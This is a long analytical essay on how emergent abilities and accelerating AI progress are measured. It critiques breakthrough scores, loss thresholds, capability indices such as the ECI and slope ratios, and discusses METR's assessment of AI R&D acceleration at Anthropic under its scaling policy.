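Removing a model from the invented ladder affects some measures more than others, even though the scores contain no noise. Removing each model in turn, starting with the smallest, gives the ten-token task breakthrough scores of 2.7, 2.8, 2.1, 7.7 and 4.0. Four evenly spaced models on a straight line would score 3. A developer who skipped the 10^23 model would therefore see a large breakthrough, while one who skipped the 10^22 model would see none. But the curvature, calculated with the formula for uneven spacing, stays positive whichever model we remove, and the steepest slope stays at the top of the ladder.

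### A common curve against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed pretraining loss as a better axis than compute for plotting abilities. Its models are small by current standards, but few later experiments have been as well controlled. Every model had the same tokenizer, nearly the same architecture and the same training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese.

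Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They tested all the models on twelve benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese.

The three large models followed separate curves on most tests when the researchers plotted scores against compute, but they followed the same curve when the researchers plotted scores against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly got about the same score if they had reached the same loss.

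On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, the large models' scores stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. These four were MMLU, the maths problems of GSM8K, the Chinese exam C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Their shared threshold is less striking because they are only two kinds of test, each in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues think the four are harder than the other eight. The answer format probably isn't the reason, since the reading test RACE has a format much like MMLU's and improved from the start.

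A fixed threshold in loss would explain why thresholds in model size move around. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞, N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below η, the critical size is

N* = N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose α is 0.3 and the loss threshold η is 2.2. If more training text lowers L∞ from 1.8 to 1.7 and the other constants stay the same, the critical size falls by about half. The ability then seems to emerge in a much smaller model, although the loss threshold is unchanged.

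### What the threshold says about scoring rules

Du and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule had created the threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer, which changes continuously. These scores too began to improve at a loss of about 2.2.

The Brier score is harder to interpret because it also improved before the threshold. For a four-option question, it is the sum of the squared errors on all four probabilities. A model that always puts its full probability on option A averages 1.5 if the correct answers are spread evenly, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. A drop from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has stopped being confident without reason, and progress on the questions themselves begins below 0.75. On both exams, the models scored below 0.75 only after the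 loss threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had smoothed with the Brier score. They suspect, reasonably, that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, giving every option equal probability would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show improvement among models that had not beaten this baseline.

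These results support much of the sceptics' case. Model size has no special role, because a smaller model can cross the same threshold with enough training. The score also climbs gradually after the threshold, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump. However, the results also indicate that not every bend comes from a harsh metric, and the evidence for this is fairly good on the two exams. The evidence is weaker on GSM8K, because Du and colleagues scored both versions only by exact match. The original objection therefore still applies to two of their four cases.

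The evidence for the threshold also comes from three training runs in one model family. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four hard tests, so their results don't show what happens past the threshold. Du and colleagues checked the common curve on two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, and it mostly held, though LLaMA-65B, the largest LLaMA model, did worse than the smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of training. But they could not test the threshold on either family, because the largest Pythia model never got above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and the LLaMA developers released no intermediate checkpoints or curves for those tests.

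### Equal loss on different text

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so loss thresholds can't be compared directly between model families that use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, at 0.55 nats per character. If the first model's tokenizer averages four characters per token and the second's averages five, their losses are 2.2 and 2.75 nats per token. A reader who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that the second model was far from the threshold.

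Loss also depends on the training text, since some text is easier to predict. The 2022 study of training trajectories found that performance on its breakthrough tasks began to improve sharply at a loss of about 2.1, close to the other study's threshold of 2.2. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different text and different tokenizers.

Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public set of text and correcting for vocabulary size, which should account for differences in tokenizers. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities even when their tokenizers and architectures differ, as long as they trained on the same data. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of two versions of OpenLLaMA on the same separate set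 of text, and the second version still began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

The choice of that separate text can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead when loss was measured on C4 and behind when it was measured on the code.

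This is probably because RedPajama contains far more code than C4. A model trained on C4 predicts code badly for its general level of ability, so if it matches a RedPajama model on code, it is probably better at English. Any threshold in loss would shift in the same way, and there is no neutral text on which to measure its true value.

### How often tasks scale regularly

The finding by Lourie and colleagues that only 39% of tasks scale predictably comes from 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. A task counted as regular if its score y was close to

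y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are constants. Eighteen tasks passed. The other 28 fell into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-curve. Only the last group resembles emergence, so the remaining 61% is not an estimate of how many tasks jump. It does mean that a measure designed to tell a smooth rise from a sudden one will often meet curves that are neither.

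A task's group can also change with the experiment. Ten of the tasks appear in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, which used some of the same training text. Lourie and colleagues put both sets of models on the same axis by measuring loss on C4, and they show three tasks on which the trends differed:

- CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the first study and followed a clean law in the second. The first study had used fewer answer choices.
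- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved in the first study and showed no trend in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

Each of these differences could arise without any difference in what the models can learn. The BoolQ case is especially relevant to jumps, because a ladder that covers only the flat part of a curve will make it look as if models can't improve on the task, while one that begins just before the rise will make improvement look steady.

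Lourie and colleagues describe current practice in two projects and don't claim that irregular scaling is inevitable. Better methods might make more tasks predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* points to one improvement, more thorough tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. The paper fits scaling laws for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. No law was visible when 4 or 16 combinations of settings were tried at each size, but one appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

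Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the small models will usually be further from their best than the large ones, so performance will appear to improve faster with scale than it does. Two model families could show different curvature for this reason alone, and developers rarely publish enough detail to rule it out.

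### Four training runs and the order of tasks

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) includes a direct test of agreement between model families, though most of the paper is a mathematical theory of why scaling rates differ. The test is an audit of published accuracy curves for four models: Pythia-6.9B, Amber-7B, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B. The curves plot accuracy against training checkpoint, not model size. The tasks are simple operations on text, such as putting a word in capitals, and composites that chain several of them together.

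Wang asked whether different models learn the tasks in the same order. For each pair of tasks, the agreement score is the share of model pairs that learn the two tasks in the same order. Random orders would give an average score of one half.

To order the tasks, the audit assigns each one a date, and two of its methods for doing so give quite different results. Max-slope picks the checkpoint where lightly smoothed accuracy makes its largest single gain, regardless of the gain's size. The other method uses the area under the accuracy curve, on the principle that a task learned early has a larger area.

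By area, the models agree fairly well. Models from different families put 86% of task pairs in the same order, excluding pairs where one task is a component of the other. The two OLMo2 models agree on 93%. That fits the idea that families have their own learning order, but these two are the only pair from the same family, and they also share their training mixtures and an unusual pattern of checkpoints.

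Agreement by area is also weak evidence about jumps. The area is the average accuracy over training, so a task that improves steadily and one that jumps halfway through can have the same area. A high agreement score may mean only that the same tasks are easy for every model.

Max-slope is more relevant to a study of jumps, but it is much less stable. Wang compared agreement between a composite task and one of its components with agreement between two unrelated simple tasks. If models learn skills in a natural sequence, agreement should be higher for the first kind of pair. The table shows how the difference depends on the weighting.

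| Weighting of task pairs | Difference by max-slope | Difference by area |
|---|---|---|
| Every task pair counts equally | +0.278 | +0.128 |
| Pairs with more usable model comparisons count more | +0.017 | +0.142 |
| Only pairs with usable data from all four models | −0.133 | +0.145 |

The max-slope result is so fragile because the audit discards ties, which removes most of the data. Max-slope gives a checkpoint number, so two tasks can easily tie. Four models should provide six comparisons for each pair of tasks, but about two thirds of the pairs had only one, so their agreement could only be 0 or 1. The last row of the table uses only 13 task pairs.

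Removing a model can also change the sign of the result. In a stricter version of the test, Wang compared each composite's agreement with its own components to its agreement with unrelated simple tasks. Measured by max-slope, the average difference was −0.068, but without OLMo2-1B it was +0.022. Thirteen of the 17 composites had a difference of exactly zero, so the other four determined the result. Measured by area, the average difference was +0.029 and stayed positive whichever model was left out, but it was compatible with zero.

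Uneven checkpoint spacing also distorts max-slope, which ignores the number of training steps between checkpoints. If accuracy rose by one point every thousand steps, max-slope would equal the gain across the widest gap between checkpoints. Pythia and Amber have roughly even checkpoints, but OLMo2's are dense early in training and sparse later. The same fault makes the breakthrough score depend on which model sizes a developer trained. Area is much less sensitive to spacing. Recalculating it by training step changed the order of only 3.0% of task pairs in OLMo2-1B and 1.5% in OLMo2-7B.

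The two methods even disagree about whether models learn a component before its composite. The component came first in 62% of the cases with a clear order when measured by area, but in only 25% when measured by max-slope, which would mean that models usually learn the whole before the part. Answer formats explain some of this. At one OLMo2 checkpoint, the model scored 81% at giving the first letter of a word in capitals but 7% at giving the first letter, because the simpler task had stricter rules about answer format.

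Wang sensibly treats max-slope as exploratory and the whole audit as descriptive. Four runs that differ in data, size and checkpoint spacing can't show why two families disagree, but they can show that when a jump appears to happen depends heavily on how someone reads the curve. This weakens any claim that a jump happens at the same point in different families.

### Two sizes and four subjects

Benchmarks can also disagree within one family. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that legal reasoning changes abruptly with scale while mathematical reasoning does not change. The study compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, using one dataset for each of four subjects. It examines hidden states (the models' internal representations at each token) while the models write step-by-step answers.

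The main measure is the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in these states. The second, alignment, measures how similar the paths from first state to last state are in direction, and equals 1 when they all point the same way. The third divides the number of dimensions across a whole dataset by the typical number within one answer.

| Subject | Dimensions, 8B to 70B | Alignment, change | Ratio, 8B to 70B |
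|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 to 274 | +0.22 | 9.82 to 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 501 to 501 | −0.01 | 9.82 to 9.82 |
| Science | 237 to 235 | +0.15 | 4.65 to 1.03 |
| Code | 115 to 92 | +0.18 | 1.12 to 1.10 |

Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization" and describes it as a phase transition. But results from only two model sizes can't show whether the change is sharp or gradual, which Anderson lists as a limitation. Two sizes give one local slope and no curvature, and the breakthrough score of any two different values is always 1 or −1. A steady fall from 501 to 274 dimensions over a ninefold increase in size would produce the same table. The models also come from successive releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

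Law stands out on the number of dimensions, but not clearly on alignment or the ratio. On alignment, the 95% confidence intervals for law, science and code overlap heavily (0.14 to 0.30, 0.08 to 0.22 and 0.08 to 0.28). A researcher using only that measure would have reported that all three subjects changed and mathematics didn't. On the ratio, science changed in much the same way as law.

The numbers may also be unreliable. Law in the small model and mathematics in both models have exactly the same values, 501 and 9.82, although the two models have hidden states of different sizes. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence. One possible explanation is a ceiling in the calculation, which could hide large changes in mathematics. The ratio for law in the small model is also inconsistent, given as 9.82 in the results but about 1.1 in the discussion.

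Anderson calculates the dimensions of each dataset from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its reasoning. The result therefore describes how the models represent legal questions more than how they reason about them. Dividing the dimensions by the ratio shows that a typical legal answer went from about 51 dimensions to about 280. Most of the tenfold fall in the ratio came from individual answers spreading out, which is hard to reconcile with compression. Longer answers alone could cause this spread.

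Comparisons between subjects are no more reliable. The code dataset has 164 problems and the mathematics dataset has 7,473. Because 164 points can vary in at most 163 dimensions, code was bound to look more compact than mathematics. A useful follow-up would give every subject the same number of questions, use at least two datasets for each, and include several model sizes from one release.

### Tested and untested

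In the table, "untested" marks a comparison that none of the studies discussed so far makes.

| Measure | Kind of stability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a benchmark score | Same sign for the same task in two families | Untested |
| Breakthrough score | Different random seeds at the same sizes | Varies from a clear jump to a nearly straight line |
| Breakthrough score | Same tasks flagged in two families | Untested |
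| Surprise residual | Same tasks surprising in two families | Untested |
| Checkpoint with the steepest gain | Reweighting, or removing one of four models | Sign of the result changes |
| Area under the accuracy curve | Reweighting, or removing one of four models | Sign holds, but the measure doesn't locate jumps |
| Loss threshold for an ability | Three model sizes trained on the same data | Holds at a loss of about 2.2 |
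| Loss threshold for an ability | Different training data | Differs between two versions of OpenLLaMA |
| Shape of a score plotted against loss | Two experimental setups with ten shared tasks | Differs on at least three tasks |
| Critical size from two benchmarks | Different model families | Varies by a factor of 60 |
| Dimensions of hidden states | Two model sizes, one dataset per subject | Fall by 45% in law, no change in mathematics |
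| Dimensions of hidden states | Intermediate sizes, other families, second datasets | Untested |

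## Changes of slope in capability indices over time

The earlier comparisons all relate scores to a training variable, such as compute, model size or loss. Developers seldom publish these variables for the most capable systems, but they do announce release dates. People looking for jumps at the frontier therefore usually plot capability against release date and look for a change in slope.

Change over time reflects several changes at once, because each year developers spend more on compute, find better training methods, collect better data and increasingly use AI in their own research. If the five models on the invented ladder come out a year apart, the log-odds of their one-token accuracy rise by 0.63 a year up to the middle model and by 0.74 a year after it, which is 1.2 times as fast. If the developer's budget grows faster and the last two models arrive at six-month intervals instead,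 the later rate is 2.3 times the earlier one, even though the models and the relation between compute and accuracy are the same.

### One number from many benchmarks

A trend over several years needs a yardstick that lasts that long. Single benchmarks don't, because weak models all score near the floor and strong ones near the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale and placed about 200 models on it. They assume that each model has a single capability θ, and that its score on a benchmark follows an S-curve. Leaving out marks for guessing, a logistic version is

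score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores on it climb from floor to ceiling. The fit estimates all these numbers together from whatever scores exist. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The formula does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor.

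Scores for older models are less certain. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. That interval covers more than a year of progress at the pace of the time, so the early part of the trend is an unreliable basis for comparison.

The choice of benchmarks can also change which way an index bends. On the invented ladder, log-odds accelerate on one-token tests and decelerate on ten-token tests. Benchmark choice may also explain the difference between the ECI and the version that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, computes for itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more multi-step tasks, while progress at the top of the ECI comes more from mathematics. He says he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference.

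### Computing a slope ratio

To measure a speed-up, choose a breakpoint, fit one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divide:

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change. Shifting the index or changing the size of its unit has no effect on the ratio.

In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. It also found that the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grew 40% faster from October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

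Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. In the September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models of each kind and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the old rate. A fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen before September to reach that level. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a fitted bend in April is compatible with a jump in September.

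The ratio also depends on the breakpoint. Thirteen reasoning models each set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Fitting straight lines to their scores before and after the break, with the model at the break included in both fits, gives quite different ratios for three breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 0.93 |
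| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.7 | 18.3 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 1.28 |

Progress slows slightly after the April break, because the six-point jump from o1-mini to o1 makes the short early segment steep, but it speeds up by almost half after the October break. The scatter around the lines alone gives that middle ratio a standard error of about 0.2, which doesn't account for choosing the breakpoint that looks most dramatic.

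Fitting only record-setters can also hide a lull. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model released by 13 August beat it, although the trend line had risen to 164.5 by then. Because the lull adds no points to the fit, it will affect the slope only when a model sets the next record, through that model's date and score.

### Eight curves on four metrics

A ratio of slopes assumes two straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared that assumption with seven others. In the formulas below, t is the time since the first observation and the other letters are fitted constants.

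| Curve | Form | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Different for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | One line, with a break if the data justify it | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Grows very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Grows steadily |
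| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

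To test how well each curve predicted, the researchers fitted it to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and refitted it, repeating the process. Before comparing the curves, they chose errors over the next six months as the main test. They also prepared each dataset in four ways, one of which interpolated between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress. They then removed single observations, or blocks of 10% of the data, to check whether the same curve still predicted best.

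The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models performed best overall, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves came close on each metric, so the longer-term outlook is very uncertain. A hyperbola can resemble a quadratic over six months, but over several years the hyperbola goes to infinity.

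The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight that no forecaster had. The first fits to the ECI stop in June 2024, before there were reasoning models to fit a line to or any reason to treat them as a category. Held-out testing guards against tuning the constants to the answers, but it can't fully guard against choosing which curves to test after seeing how events turned out. The curve's name is also not enough to establish the cause of the change in slope. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, and more compute when models answer questions, over the same few months.

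On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Recent training has not focused on working within the tight limits WeirdML sets on attempts and tools, which may explain why progress on it didn't speed up. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a modest change in slope. The three metrics that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may be much smaller for work that is hard to grade.

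### How soon a new bend would show

Ho and colleagues proposed using the index to detect whether AI has begun to automate AI research, which they reasoned should make capability scores rise faster. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months.

Detecting an acceleration is likely to take longer in real data than in the simulations. In the simulations, progress accelerated suddenly at a single breakpoint, and Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be more gradual. Real records are also sparse, with one new record-setting reasoning model every seven or eight weeks. Suppose the true rate had doubled on 9 June 2026, the day of the last record in Epoch AI's September data. A new record exactly on the faster line would have stayed inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval until about 12 November, five months later. Several high scores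 in a row would signal the change sooner, but only if developers released that many record-setting models.

The research behind a model happens before anyone can test it, which adds a further delay before any of this begins. A public index also can't include the model until it is released.

### One high point or a steeper line

Anthropic has a specific reason to measure the slope of its own progress, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures that apply at each level of capability, contains a threshold for research speeding up. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold requires two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes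 doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the testing report that accompanies the model, gives slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The low end is just under the threshold and the high end is more than twice it. A single strong model can produce a range like this. For example, an index might gain 8 points a year, with a new model every three months and every model on the trend line except the latest, which lands 5.8 points above it. The slope ratio is then 1.6 if the later segment contains five models, 2.5 if it contains three, and 3.9 if it contains only two.

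Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, its next model after Mythos Preview, reportedly places Mythos Preview 5.8 index points above the trend and Opus 4.7 1.0 point above it. These are raw residuals, so we can't say how surprising either one is without the standard error of each forecast. The difference suggests a one-off jump more than a steeper trend, but only weakly, because Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run and Opus 4.7 may not have been a frontier model by Anthropic's own standards.

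Later models can separate the two explanations. Their scores should stay a constant distance above the old line after a one-off jump, but keep moving further from it after a change in slope. Fitting a line too soon confuses these cases. For example, if the imagined index jumps by 5.8 points at the third of five quarterly models and all later models keep the gain, the slope ratio is 1.87 even though the underlying rate never changes.

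### METR's estimate of 1.9

Anthropic let outsiders examine the scores of several such later models that the public hadn't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* show that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on the company's version of the index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged the overall rate to be around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

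Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

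Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the larger training run gave Mythos a one-off boost, and that allowing for it reduces the ratio to about 1.4. That would still be some acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index scores were not METR's main evidence but the only part Anthropic hadn't redacted.

The ratio also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, though Rodriguez says that almost every version came out near two. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, close to the 1.45 that Epoch's public records give for the same month. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models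 could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the gain since then could not be real.

The earlier growth rate also needs scrutiny. Infobae reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 25% higher, the ratio of recent to earlier growth would be 1.5. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. But benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that mathematics scores haven't sped up much, even though AI has been helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

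METR had Anthropic's compute figures, so it could also address the main weakness of the time axis. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This rules out the cause of the invented ladder's ratio of 2.3. It doesn't fully answer Ord, because a single public release can use unusually large compute even when compute grows at a steady average rate.

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The support for this is much harder to assess. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those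 answers as very weak evidence, and a whole company doesn't speed up in proportion to its researchers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

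### A threshold inside the error bars

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that progress was accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

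Both statements are true of 1.97, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, because METR's later interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and is more than forty times as wide as that difference. A few more months of scores would not settle whether the true ratio was above or below 2 in July. A developer that waits until a slope ratio is clearly above 2 will act long after the real rate has doubled.

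On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. Anthropic says it looked ahead because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, which is a sensible reason. But it doesn't specify which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast even after the models arrive.

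### Capability has no natural unit

A slope ratio treats every point on the index as an equal amount of progress. Critics can object that nothing about capability requires this. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 16 hours over two years. On a logarithmic scale, progress is steady and the slope ratio is 1. On a linear scale, the time horizon grows by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, so the ratio is 4. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to the ECI, the same progress is a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in task length. Changing the vertical scale can therefore add or remove a bend, as it can when benchmark scores are plotted against compute.

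The phrase "two years of progress in one" has the same problem. Anthropic's latest models gained points in a range of the index that none of its earlier models had reached, so there is no earlier rate of progress in that range to compare with. The comparison is valid only if ten points at the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

Assuming that all benchmarks follow the same kind of S-curve fixes the index's scale and gives a point a definite meaning in terms of odds. But a different family of curves would stretch some parts of the scale more than others, and real benchmarks needn't all fit one family. The ladder's one-token and ten-token tests don't, since no index can make the log-odds of both rise in a straight line.

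Held-out prediction can favour one curve over another, and Epoch's comparison shows how to test this. But a straight line on the ECI and the matching exponential in task length predict that models will reach the same levels on the same dates, so no result could favour one over the other. (Errors have different relative sizes on the two scales, so when two other curves predict about equally well, the choice of scale may change which one does better.) Good predictions therefore justify planning around the curve, but they don't settle whether to call it an acceleration.

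Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the scale. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier, set the record among non-reasoning models with 135.2. GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 and still scored lower than it. An order-preserving change of scale can't alter this ranking, but it could remove the steeper slope of reasoning models, so their advantage at that time is more secure than their steeper slope. Comparing the ECI with WeirdML could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the scale. If the two indices had risen in step before reasoning models and only the ECI then pulled ahead, a rescaling that straightened the ECI would put a bend in WeirdML when applied to both. With only a year of early WeirdML data, it is still very uncertain whether the indices followed this pattern.

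Whether a score falls outside a forecast interval fixed in advance does not depend on how the index is scaled. For a model that sets a new record on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 170 and a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Relabelling the index would move the ends of the interval along with the model's score, so a score above 176 on the current scale would still be a surprise.
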